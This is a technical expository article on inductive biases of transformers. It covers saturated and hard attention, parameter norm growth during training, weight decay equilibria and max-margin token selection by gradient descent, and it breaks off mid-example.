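# Inductive biases that training imposes on transformers: attention saturation and the functions models learn

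## Attention scores, softmax and the meaning of saturation

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, mainly text, using an operation called attention. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, and most large language models now use it. Gradient descent sets the network's parameters by repeatedly adjusting them a little in the direction that lowers the error on the training data. The data alone do not determine which function the network learns. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ yes-or-no functions on strings of 20 bits, and labels for 10,000 of these strings still leave $2^{1{,}038{,}576}$ functions that fit them all. An *inductive bias* is a tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others that fit the same training data.

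One proposed bias of transformers is *saturation*. As the parameters grow, attention approaches a discrete rule that either selects a few positions or averages over many, and a network made of such rules computes a narrower range of functions than transformers in general. Other proposed biases are toward functions whose output seldom changes when a single input symbol changes, and toward low-rank parameter matrices. Saturation takes the most explanation because it describes a limit that depends on how attention turns scores into weights.

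### One attention head

Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector $x_i$. An attention head multiplies every token vector by three parameter matrices, which gives a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, compare the keys to an index: a query finds the keys relevant to it, and the head retrieves the values filed under those keys. The attention score, or attention logit, measures relevance by a dot product,

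$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the row of scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j s_{ij} v_j.$$

The attention weights in a row depend only on the differences between its scores, since $s_{ij}/s_{ik} = e^{z_{ij}-z_{ik}}$. Adding 100 to every score in the row doesn't change the weights, but multiplying unequal scores by 100 does, because it makes their differences 100 times larger.

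A layer runs several heads in parallel, adds their combined output to the token vector and passes the sum through a small feedforward network. The next layer does the same with its own parameters.

Encoders and decoders differ in which positions the sum covers. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to the whole sequence. In a decoder such as GPT, *causal masking* restricts position $i$ to positions 1 to $i$, because the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The number of competing keys in a decoder therefore grows along the text, from one at the first token to 4,000 at the 4,000th.

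### Soft, hard, saturated and uniform attention

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the scores in a single row. Let $M$ be the set of positions that share the highest score, and $m$ its size. Four rules for turning scores into weights recur in the literature.

| Attention | Weight on position $j$ | Weights for scores (2, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$ | 0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 |
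| Saturated (average-hard) | $1/m$ if $j$ is in $M$, otherwise 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |
| Hard (unique-hard) | 1 if $j$ is the first position in $M$, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Uniform | $1/N$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Real transformers use soft attention. The other rules are idealizations that make proofs possible. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) point out in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* that saturated attention is the same as hard attention when a single position has the highest score, and the same as uniform attention when all positions tie. They also define a weaker version, in which each head is either always hard or always uniform. Breaking ties by choosing the first position is a convention, and any fixed rule would work.

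How a head handles tied scores decides whether it can count. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction for a causally masked head that reads strings of the letters a and b. Every key and every query equals 1, so all scores tie, and the value of a token is $(1,0)$ for an a and $(0,1)$ for a b. After the prefix aabab, the saturated head outputs $(3/5, 2/5)$, the share of each letter so far. Later parts of the model can compare the two entries to check whether the string has as many a's as b's, at any length. A hard head with the same scores returns $(1,0)$, the value of the first token, whatever the rest of the string contains.

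### The limit of large parameters

Soft attention approaches saturated attention as its scores are multiplied by ever larger constants. Multiplying the scores (2, 2, 1, 0) by 5 changes the weights from about (0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05) to about (0.498, 0.498, 0.003, 0.00002), and in the limit they are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). If the highest score outside $M$ is $g$ below the maximum, then after the scores are multiplied by $c$, the total weight outside $M$ is at most $(N-m)e^{-cg}/m$, which shrinks exponentially in $c$. Cotterell and colleagues get the same rule by dividing the scores by a temperature that falls to zero.

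Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, apply the limit to a whole network. For a network $f$ with input $x$ and parameter vector $\theta$, the *saturated network* is

$$\mathrm{s}f(x;\theta) = \lim_{c\to\infty} f(x; c\theta)$$

for each input at which the limit exists. Under this scaling a sigmoid, which normally varies smoothly between 0 and 1, becomes a step, and softmax becomes saturated attention. Other components do not settle so neatly. The output of a transformer encoder without bias terms grows roughly in proportion to $c$, so its length has no finite limit although its direction can have one. The measurements in the paper compare directions, by cosine similarity.

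Scaling the parameters by $c$ scales the attention scores by much more than $c$. In the encoder that Merrill and colleagues analyse, the vectors entering a layer grow roughly like $c$, queries and keys like $c^2$, and scores like $c^4$. Multiplying the parameters by about 1.5 therefore multiplies the scores by about 5.

The limit can change what a head does. If two positions have scores of 2 and 1.99, soft attention gives them weights of 0.5025 and 0.4975, so the head in effect averages them. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 widens the gap from 0.01 to 10 and changes the weights to 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the head now selects the first position. In the limit, a head averages only positions whose scores tie exactly, which requires special circumstances, such as keys that are all equal or a repeated token with no information about position. Multiplying the parameters, rather than the scores,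 by $c = 1{,}000$ increases the scores by a factor of about $10^{12}$, so a gap of $10^{-11}$ is enough to separate two positions.

How much rescaling changes softmax depends on the gap between the highest score and the next highest. A lemma in the norm-growth paper instead states that the change shrinks exponentially with the norm of the score vector, which fails when the top scores are close. For the scores $(t,\, t-0.01)$, multiplying by 1,000 moves the first weight from 0.5025 to nearly 1, however large $t$ is. The saturated network is still well defined, but it can poorly describe a trained network whose heads have many close scores, even if the trained network's parameters are very large.

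### How much spread a sharp head needs

How large do scores have to be before a head concentrates on one position? Let the *score spread* $\Delta$ be the largest minus the smallest score in the row. For a given spread, the top position gets the most weight when the other $N-1$ positions all sit at the minimum, so no single weight can exceed

$$s_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $1-\varepsilon$ and solving for $\Delta$ gives the least spread that puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on one key:

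$$\Delta = \ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 4,000 keys and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the head needs a spread of about 12.9. With 100 keys it needs 9.2, and with a million, 18.4. Each tenfold increase in the number of keys raises the required spread by about 2.3, and each tenfold cut in the weight that leaks to other positions raises it by nearly the same amount. A head with a spread of 5 can give one key at most 0.60 of the weight among 100 keys, but at most 0.036 among 4,000. A spread of 10 raises the limit for 4,000 keys to 0.85.

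These are best cases, because a real row has competitors scattered between the minimum and the maximum and needs more spread for the same sharpness. The size of a score is at most $\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|\,\|W_QW_K^\top\|/\sqrt{d_k}$, where the matrix norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. Transformers normalize the length of their token vectors, so a large spread generally requires large parameters. A head whose parameters are small at the start of training therefore cannot yet be sharp over a long text.

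### What happens to the gradient

Sharp attention also affects further learning. Gradient descent has to pass through softmax in order to change the scores, and the derivative of the weights with respect to the scores is the Jacobian matrix

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(s) - ss^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial z_j} = s_i(\delta_{ij} - s_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. When all the weight is on one position, $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ and $ss^\top$ are the same matrix and $J$ is zero. Small changes in the scores then have no effect on the output, and the scores get no gradient.

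The derivatives approach zero gradually. In the running example, multiplying the scores by 5 reduces the derivative of the third position's weight with respect to its own score from 0.125 to about 0.003. *Learning Less Is More* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong match can persist in decoders early in training. Once one key has most of the weight, the gradient that could raise another key's score is proportional to that other key's small weight.

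When two positions tie with weight 1/2 each, the corresponding block of $J$ has entries of 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 off it. A gradient can therefore still move weight from one position to the other, and will do so whenever one of the two values serves the task better. Training can still shift the attention weights of a head that averages in this way, unlike those of a head with a single winner. However, with $N$ tied positions, each entry of $J$ is at most about $1/N$.

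### What a network can express and what training finds

None of this implies that gradient descent leads to saturated networks. An architecture's capacity is the set of functions it can compute with some setting of its parameters, and the set that training reaches can be far smaller. For example, Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that even a simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a state of fixed size, can simulate any Turing machine, but their proof assumes unlimited time and infinitely precise numbers, and no one trains networks under those conditions.

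The idea of saturation came out of an attempt to close this gap for recurrent networks. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) allowed one step of computation per input symbol and took the limit of large parameters, which he then called the asymptotic case. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) updates each memory cell by multiplying the old content by one gate and adding a candidate value multiplied by another. In the limit, the gates are 0 or 1 and the candidate is 1 or −1, so at every step the cell keeps or erases its content and then adds −1, 0 or 1. The cell is therefore a counter, and after $n$ symbols it can hold a number of different values proportional to $n$. The simple recurrent network and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) keep their states between −1 and 1. Their saturated versions have a fixed number of states regardless of input length, so they cannot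 count without bound.

Saturated LSTMs closely resemble classical counter machines, but the match is not exact. For instance, a saturated LSTM can test whether a counter is at most 5, whereas a classical machine can test only whether it is zero. Because of this difference, *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) defines a "threshold counter machine".

Merrill's experiments gave the theory mixed support. He trained networks with two hidden units on strings of $n$ a's, $n$ b's and a final c, with $n$ up to 1,000, and tested them with $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200. The LSTM, the GRU and the simple recurrent network all scored 99.9 or 100 per cent, even though the saturated versions of the last two cannot count. When he added a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the recurrent state, the LSTM stayed at 99.9 per cent, but the simple network fell to 49.9 and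 the GRU to 53.9. Training had therefore found solutions outside the saturated capacity, but they were fragile. In another test, an LSTM with attention learned to reverse strings of about 10 symbols perfectly but scored only 51.7 per cent on strings of about 50, even though it has enough memory in the limit to reverse a string.

In 2020 Merrill, Weiss and colleagues conjectured from this pattern that the ranking of recurrent networks by what their saturated versions can express also holds for what the unsaturated networks learn in practice. They tested this on the LSTM and the QRNN, a related network whose gates see only a short window of recent symbols, so it can keep a count but cannot act on it. One test language contained the strings whose numbers of a's and b's differ by less than 5. A saturated one-layer QRNN with a linear readout cannot recognize this language, and the trained QRNN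 at first appeared to fail even at the training length of 64. An erratum withdrew that result because the experiment had used a weaker variant of the QRNN. The correct version reached 100 per cent accuracy at length 64. As strings grew longer, its accuracy fell sooner than that of the other networks, so the predicted ranking held as a difference in generalization.

The survey *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) restates the conjecture more broadly as the claim that the saturated network captures the behaviour that is most stable or most learnable. The noise experiment gives some direct support for stability. Learnability was supported only by a correlation. It also needed a mechanism, because a limit at infinite parameters is of little interest if training never moves towards it. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues proposed that gradient descent itself provides one for transformers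 by making the parameters grow.

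## Growth of the weights during training

T5 is an encoder-decoder language model from Google, and its base version has 220 million parameters. Merrill and colleagues measured its parameter norm, the Euclidean length of the parameter vector $\theta_t$ after $t$ training steps, at 104 saved checkpoints from one pretraining run. They measured only the encoder and left out the embeddings, because word vectors that training rarely updates can obscure the trend. The norm grew in proportion to $\sqrt t$, and the fit was almost exact ($r^2 = 1.00$). Each layer's norm also grew in proportion to $\sqrt t$, with faster growth in later layers.

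They also trained language models with 38 million parameters on two small text collections, Wikitext-2 and the Penn Treebank. The norm of the weights grew in every model, under both common placements of layer normalization, the operation that rescales each token vector to a standard length.

In T5, the cosine similarity between consecutive checkpoints quickly approached 1. Merrill and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction of the parameter vector converges, but a direction that kept changing would produce the same curve. Suppose every step has the same length and points in a random direction at right angles to the current parameters. The norm then grows like $\sqrt t$, and the expected cosine between the parameters at steps $t$ and $t+m$ is about $\sqrt{t/(t+m)}$. For checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, this reaches 0.99 by step 250,000. But the cosine between the parameters at steps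 $t$ and $2t$ stays at 0.71 however large $t$ gets, so the direction never converges.

### Homogeneity

The proposed explanation for the growth starts from how a network's output responds when all its parameters grow together. A function $f$ is *$k$-homogeneous* in its parameters if

$$f(x; c\theta) = c^k f(x;\theta) \quad \text{for all } c \ge 0.$$

A three-layer network with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and no bias terms is 3-homogeneous, so doubling every parameter multiplies the output by 8. Softmax rules out exact homogeneity in a transformer, so Merrill and colleagues define an approximate version, which allows the output at $c\theta$ to differ from $c^k f(x;\theta)$ by at most $e^{-d\|\theta\|}$, where $d$ is a positive constant. The bound must hold for every $c \geq 1$ once the parameter norm passes some threshold.

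They argue that a transformer encoder without biases is approximately 1-homogeneous by tracking the degree $k$ through a layer. The token vectors enter with degree 1, and each parameter matrix adds one. Queries and keys therefore have degree 2, and attention scores, which are their dot products, have degree 4. This is the $c^4$ growth described earlier. After softmax, the attention weights have degree about 0. Layer normalization then removes the scale of the sublayer's output and multiplies the result by a learned gain, which makes the degree 1 again. Adding the original token vector, also of degree 1, leaves the degree unchanged.

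The softmax lemma's exception for close attention scores also applies to the proof that uses it. The proof also depends on where the model applies normalization. Its encoder normalizes each sublayer's output, whereas most current models normalize the input. When the input is normalized, the sublayer's output has degree 3 (a gain and two matrices), and the residual connection adds it to a token vector of degree 1. Relative to that output, the token vector shrinks only as $1/c^2$, much more slowly than the definition requires.

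A linear classifier on top of the encoder raises the degree of homogeneity to 2. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the gradient of a $k$-homogeneous function is $(k-1)$-homogeneous, so the gradient of the classifier's output grows in proportion to the parameters. Merrill and colleagues therefore assume that the length of the update $\delta_t = \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ is proportional to $\eta_t\|\theta_t\|$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate.

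### Aligned updates and updates at right angles

The effect of an update on the norm depends on its length and on the cosine $a_t$ of its angle to the current parameters:

$$\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\theta_t\|^2 + 2a_t\|\theta_t\|\|\delta_t\| + \|\delta_t\|^2.$$

Merrill and colleagues compare two extreme cases. In *aligned dynamics*, $a_t$ approaches 1 and every update lengthens the parameter vector directly. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that gradients align this way in homogeneous networks trained for binary classification with an exponential loss and an idealized form of gradient descent. In *misaligned dynamics*, $a_t$ is 0 and the norm grows only through the last term, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either leg.

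Both predictions need a learning-rate schedule. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5, pretraining ran for 524,288 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the first 10,000 and $1/\sqrt t$ afterwards. Let the update length be $k\eta_t\|\theta_t\|$, where $k$ is now a constant of proportionality. With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the aligned case gives

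$$\frac{d\|\theta\|}{dt} = \frac{k\|\theta\|}{\sqrt t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\theta_t\| \propto e^{2k\sqrt t},$$

and the right-angle case gives

$$\frac{d\|\theta\|^2}{dt} = \frac{k^2\|\theta\|^2}{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\theta_t\| \propto t^{k^2/2}.$$

The paper reports these results as $\exp(\sqrt t)$ and $\sqrt t$ because its derivation drops constant factors. In the second case the constant is in the exponent, so it cannot be dropped. The norm grows like $\sqrt t$ only if $k = 1$. With $k = 1/2$ it grows like $t^{1/8}$, and with $k = 2$ like $t^2$. Homogeneity does not require $k$ to be 1.

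T5's optimizer may be the reason. *Adafactor* (2018) describes an algorithm that divides each gradient entry by an estimate of its usual size, which gives the update a root-mean-square size near 1, and scales the update down if that size exceeds 1. It then multiplies the update by the root-mean-square size of the weights being changed. For each weight matrix, the update therefore has length $k\eta_t\|\theta_t\|$, with $k$ at most 1 and normally close to it. The paper's recommended relative learning rate, the smaller of 0.01 and $1/\sqrt t$, is T5's schedule, which suggests that T5 used this scaling. If so, the optimizer's design and updates at right angles to the weights are enough to produce growth like $\sqrt t$, whether or not the transformer is homogeneous.

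The T5 checkpoints support the claim that updates are roughly at right angles to the parameters. The cosine between the two rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards 0. The last term in the equation for $\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2$ exceeds the alignment term only if $a_t < \|\delta_t\|/(2\|\theta_t\|)$. For a single update at step 250,000 with $k = 1$, that threshold is 0.001. But the 104 checkpoints are about 5,000 steps apart, and for changes over 5,000 steps the threshold is about 0.07, so a cosine near 0 is meaningful. Single updates cannot have stayed aligned with the parameters, because a constant cosine of 0.01 with $k = 1$ would have multiplied the norm by more than 200,000 over the training that followed the first 10,000 steps.

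The misaligned model's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Euler's theorem also states that $\theta\cdot\nabla f = 2f$ for a 2-homogeneous output, so the gradient of a nonzero output cannot be perpendicular to the parameters. The gradient of the loss can be, if scaling up all parameters together would not change the loss. Scale-invariant weights, whose size has no effect on the output, always meet this condition, but their gradient shrinks like $1/\|\theta\|$ as they grow. Plain gradient descent would therefore hardly increase their size under T5's schedule.

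| Angle of update to parameters | Update length | Norm after $t$ steps, if $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $k\eta_t\|\theta_t\|$ | $e^{2k\sqrt t}$ |
| Constant cosine $a$ | $k\eta_t\|\theta_t\|$ | about $e^{2ak\sqrt t}$ |
| Right angle | $k\eta_t\|\theta_t\|$ | $t^{k^2/2}$ |
| Right angle, scale-invariant weights, plain gradient descent | proportional to $\eta_t/\|\theta_t\|$ | $(\ln t)^{1/4}$ |

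### From growing parameters to a saturated network

Growth of the weights can lead to saturation. If the weights $\theta_t$ approach $c(t)\,\theta'$, where $c(t)$ grows without limit and $\theta'$ is a fixed vector with no zero entries, then the network's output on every input converges to that of the saturated network $\mathrm{s}f(x;\theta')$. The proof replaces $\theta_t$ by $c(t)\,\theta'$ inside the limit and applies the definition of saturation.

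The first assumption is that all parameters grow at the same rate, up to constant factors. T5 satisfies this at the level of layers, since each layer's norm grows like $\sqrt t$ and later layers differ only in the constant factor. But a layer's norm can grow this way while many of its individual parameters stay small or change sign.

Such parameters also violate the second assumption, since a parameter that stays bounded while $c(t)$ diverges is zero in the limit $\theta'$. If a head's query matrix $W_Q$ stays at a fixed size while its key matrix grows, the attention scores still grow without limit. Their order depends on $W_Q$, which is zero in $\theta'$, so $\theta'$ does not determine which position the head selects.

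The replacement step can fail when scores tie. For example, suppose a head has query $c$ and keys $c$ and $c + 1/c$ at two positions. As $c$ grows, the parameters approach $c\cdot(1,1,1)$, and the saturated network gives each position a weight of 1/2. But the actual scores differ by $c \times 1/c = 1$ at every $c$, so the actual weights stay at 0.27 and 0.73. The proposition therefore needs a further condition that either the saturated network has no ties for the maximum score, or the tied scores are also exactly equal in the actual network. This gap most affects heads that average over positions, which are the heads that can count.

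The explanation of growth is also hard to reconcile with the proposition, whose assumptions force the direction of $\theta_t$ to converge. The direction does converge under Ji and Telgarsky's aligned dynamics, but the T5 measurements fit better with updates at right angles to $\theta_t$, under which the direction can keep turning indefinitely. A network's norm can therefore grow like $\sqrt t$ without the network approaching any single saturated network.

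### Which weights make attention sharp

Even if the total norm grew uniformly, it would measure sharpness only indirectly. In a model that normalizes the inputs to attention, the length of each token vector used to compute the scores depends only on a learned gain. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that a coordinate of a token vector can grow very large without much effect on the next block, because the block receives a normalized input and responds mainly to its direction. Growth in the value matrices, feedforward matrices or embeddings raises the total norm but does not by itself enlarge the attention scores. Doubling both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ quadruples the scores, so if both matrices grew like $\sqrt t$ in fixed directions, the scores would double whenever the number of steps doubled. The published T5 curves show layers separately but do not separate the query and key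 matrices from the other weights.

The norms of queries and keys can also be misleading, because attention depends only on the products of queries and keys. Multiplying all queries by 10 and dividing all keys by 10 changes the parameter norm but not the attention weights. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) saw real training runs drift along this symmetry. They attached trainable scale factors to the query and key matrices, and the norms grew without bound when those factors had no weight decay. Light weight decay stopped the drift.

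### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the parameters $\theta$ a little at every step. In AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, it subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. The rest of the update divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size, so the step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient.

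Merrill and colleagues tested the effect on small transformers, which they trained on Wikitext-2 for one epoch (one pass over the data) with various values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$. They place the threshold above which decay prevents growth between $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, yet they call growth probable at 0.01, the default in the software library PyTorch. These statements are hard to reconcile, since they agree only if the threshold is almost exactly 0.01. Their 38-million-parameter models are better evidence for the default setting, because they were trained with it and their weights kept growing after the first epoch.

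One epoch on so small a collection is also too short to show where the norm ends up. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculated the norm for a weight vector $\omega$ with $C$ entries, on the assumption that random noise dominates the gradients. The updates then form a random walk, and the expected squared norm follows

$$E\|\omega_{i+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,E\|\omega_i\|^2 + \eta^2 C.$$

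The last term is the growth from steps at right angles to the weights, and the factor $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ is the decay. The two balance when

$$\|\omega\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}},$$

which corresponds to entries with a root-mean-square size of $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. The squared norm approaches this equilibrium exponentially, with a time constant of about $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps.

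With PyTorch's defaults, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the equilibrium size of an entry is 0.22. The usual starting size in a matrix with 768 inputs is about 0.02, so the theory predicts roughly tenfold growth. The time constant is 50,000 steps, while one epoch on Wikitext-2 in batches of 16 sequences takes at most a few thousand. At this learning rate, the norm should rise at first for any $\lambda$ below about 1, even if decay later stops it. The theory is consistent with growth at the default setting but not with a threshold below 0.01. It also predicts that the threshold is proportional to the learning rate, but Merrill and colleagues found that it depended mainly on $\lambda$.

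### Norms in current language models

Measurements from 2026 show that under current recipes, weights usually grow for only part of training, because weight decay eventually limits the growth. Velikanov and colleagues, the team behind the Falcon language models, varied the ratio of learning rate $\eta$ to weight decay $\lambda$ for individual matrices. The norm of the output matrix, which turns the final token vectors into scores for the next token, followed $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. When they ran AdamW on pure noise instead of gradients, the simulated norm matched the real run's under strong decay and stayed close to it under weak decay. The data can still influence the size of a matrix, but only under strong pressure. When the team removed the learned gain in front of the output matrix and chose settings with a very small equilibrium norm, predictions needed larger scores than that norm allowed,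 and training pushed the norm above it.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder with 1.6 billion parameters for a full-length run of 400 billion tokens, using AdamW with $\lambda = 0.1$. The norms of the query and key matrices stopped growing after about 120 to 180 billion tokens, which is close to what the random-walk formula predicts. At the peak learning rate of 0.00045, the formula's time constant is 11,100 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, and the norm should be near equilibrium after two or three time constants. Contrary to the prediction, the norms of the value matrices kept growing until the end of training, though at a slowing rate, and were larger in later layers.

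In this model, however, the scale of the query and key matrices does not affect the sharpness of attention. The network normalizes every query and key before it computes a score, so any common factor in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ cancels. Many other models multiply the normalized queries and keys by learned gains, which can sharpen attention even after the matrices have stopped growing. These gains grew steadily in an earlier attempt, where a software error was setting the query gradients to zero, so Donaghy and colleagues removed them as a precaution.

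Faster growth in later layers may be more general than the $\sqrt t$ law. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) examined six open models, including Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and found that average weight norms tend to increase with depth. All six use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the feedforward networks. These are finished models, so we can't tell from them when the differences arose.

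Weight growth also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a newer optimizer, gives every direction in a matrix update the same size. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, proved that at a constant learning rate the weight norm under Muon can grow as fast as $t$ without weight decay but stays bounded with it. In their tests on a 160-million-parameter model, the best runs with decay reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 22.0, against 22.5 for the best run without it, which gives developers a practical reason to keep decay on. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds in a random-walk model that averaging gradients over a long history raises the norm at which weight decay stabilizes the weights.

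A change to the Muon optimizer could bring back growth like $\sqrt t$. Glentis and colleagues propose removing from each Muon update the component that points along the current weights. The update is then orthogonal to the weights, so the norm grows at most like $\sqrt t$ at a constant learning rate, even without weight decay. In long training runs, this version predicted text better than a version of Muon that holds the norm fixed.

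The proposition on saturation does not apply to a model with ordinary weight decay, because its parameters do not diverge. Its weights can still reach an equilibrium size large enough for sharp attention. An example is a model as wide as OPEN-1B, with token vectors of 2,048 entries, but without normalized queries and keys. For random matrices with entries of size $\sigma$ and normalized token vectors in random directions, attention scores have a standard deviation of about $2048\,\sigma^2$. This is 0.8 at OPEN-1B's initial $\sigma$ of 0.02, and 4.6 at the equilibrium for its peak learning rate and weight decay. At that equilibrium, a key three standard deviations above the mean would score nearly 14 more than the average key. A head needs a spread in scores of at least 12.9 to put 99 per cent of its weight on one of 4,000 keys. Noise alone could therefore make attention fairly sharp, but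 the head would attend to arbitrary positions. For a head to select useful positions, the gradient has to raise their scores above the others.

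## How gradient descent separates a selected token from the rest

Researchers understand the sharpening of attention best for a single head that must select one informative token from each training sequence. There they can prove that the head's parameters grow without bound and, under further conditions, which direction they take. The proofs adapt an older result about linear classifiers.

### Linear classifiers on separable data

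A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ predicts a label $y$ of 1 or −1 from the sign of $w\cdot x$. The training data are linearly separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly. Training usually minimizes the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, which is positive for every finite $w$. Once $w$ gets all the examples right, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ is optimal.

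Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small fixed step size then follows

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM). Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example, and that distance is the *margin*. The length of $w$ therefore grows without limit, while its direction converges to the max-margin direction.

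This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$. As $w$ gets longer, the contributions differ by ever larger factors, until only those from the examples nearest the boundary, the *support vectors*, still matter. The sum of these contributions then sets the direction of $w$. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result holds for a large family of losses that decay faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

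The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving that error can require going from a thousand steps to a million.

### Separating one token in each sequence

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied a head with a single trainable query $p$, such as the embedding of a special classification token. Token $t$ has the key $k_t$ and the attention score $p\cdot k_t$. The output is

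$$f(X) = \sum_t s_t\, v\cdot x_t, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(p\cdot k_1, \dots, p\cdot k_T),$$

and its sign predicts the label $Y$. In the main results, Tarzanagh and colleagues hold the output vector $v$ fixed and train only $p$. They also show that training a key-query matrix instead gives equivalent steps.

With $v$ fixed, each token has a fixed payoff $\gamma_t = Y\,v\cdot x_t$. (The paper's term is "token score", which is easy to confuse with an attention score.) The product $Yf(X)$ is the weighted average of the payoffs, so the loss is lowest when the token with the highest payoff has all the weight. Softmax can give one token all the weight only in the limit of infinite attention scores.

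Suppose that the head selects token $\alpha_i$ in training sequence $i$. The corresponding support-vector problem is

$$p^{\mathrm{mm}}(\alpha) = \arg\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p\cdot(k_{i\alpha_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } t \ne \alpha_i.$$

This SVM separates the selected token from the other tokens in its own sequence, whereas an ordinary SVM separates examples with different labels. Multiplying the solution by $R$ makes the selected token's attention score exceed every other token's by at least $R$, so the weights approach hard attention as $R$ grows. No tokens tie for the highest score, and the direction converges. The argument that growing parameters lead to a saturated network did not establish these two conditions.

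The gradient shows why training finds this solution. For one sequence, the negative gradient of the loss $\ell(Yf)$ is

$$-\nabla_p\, \ell = |\ell'| \sum_{t<u} s_t s_u (\gamma_t-\gamma_u)(k_t-k_u).$$

Each pair of tokens moves $p$ toward the key with the higher payoff, in proportion to the product of the two tokens' attention weights. Once token $\alpha$ has nearly all the weight, this product for $\alpha$ and another token $t$ is about $e^{-p\cdot(k_\alpha-k_t)}$. The token whose score is closest to $\alpha$'s then dominates the update, just as support vectors do in a linear classifier.

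The exponential comes from softmax, not from the loss. The output is an average of fixed numbers, so $|\ell'|$ converges to a positive constant for each sequence. The theorems therefore hold for smooth decreasing losses, including the linear loss $\ell(u)=-u$, which has no decaying tail. The loss can still affect the early part of the path. In two-sequence simulations by Tarzanagh and colleagues, the linear loss favoured the sequence whose best token had the higher payoff, while the logistic loss favoured the other.

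If one minimizes the loss subject to $\|p\|\le R$ and lets $R$ grow, the direction of $p$ always converges to the max-margin solution for the highest-payoff tokens. The guarantees for gradient descent are weaker. If all the other tokens in each sequence have equal payoffs, the length of $p$ diverges from any starting point. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the direction converges to that max-margin solution from any starting point only when there is one training sequence, and they report that this restriction is tight.

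For several sequences and arbitrary payoffs, the theorem establishes only local convergence. A selection is *locally optimal* if each selected token has a higher payoff than the competitors it leads by exactly 1 in the support-vector solution. Gradient descent converges to the support-vector solution for such a selection if $p$ starts with a large enough norm and close enough to that solution's direction.

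### An example with three tokens

One of the paper's illustrations uses a sequence of three tokens with keys $A=(0,0)$, $B=(1,0)$ and $C=(-0.1,1)$. Let $C$ have payoff 1 and the others payoff 0. To select $C$, the query has to satisfy

$$-0.1p_1+p_2\ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -1.1p_1+p_2\ge 1.$$

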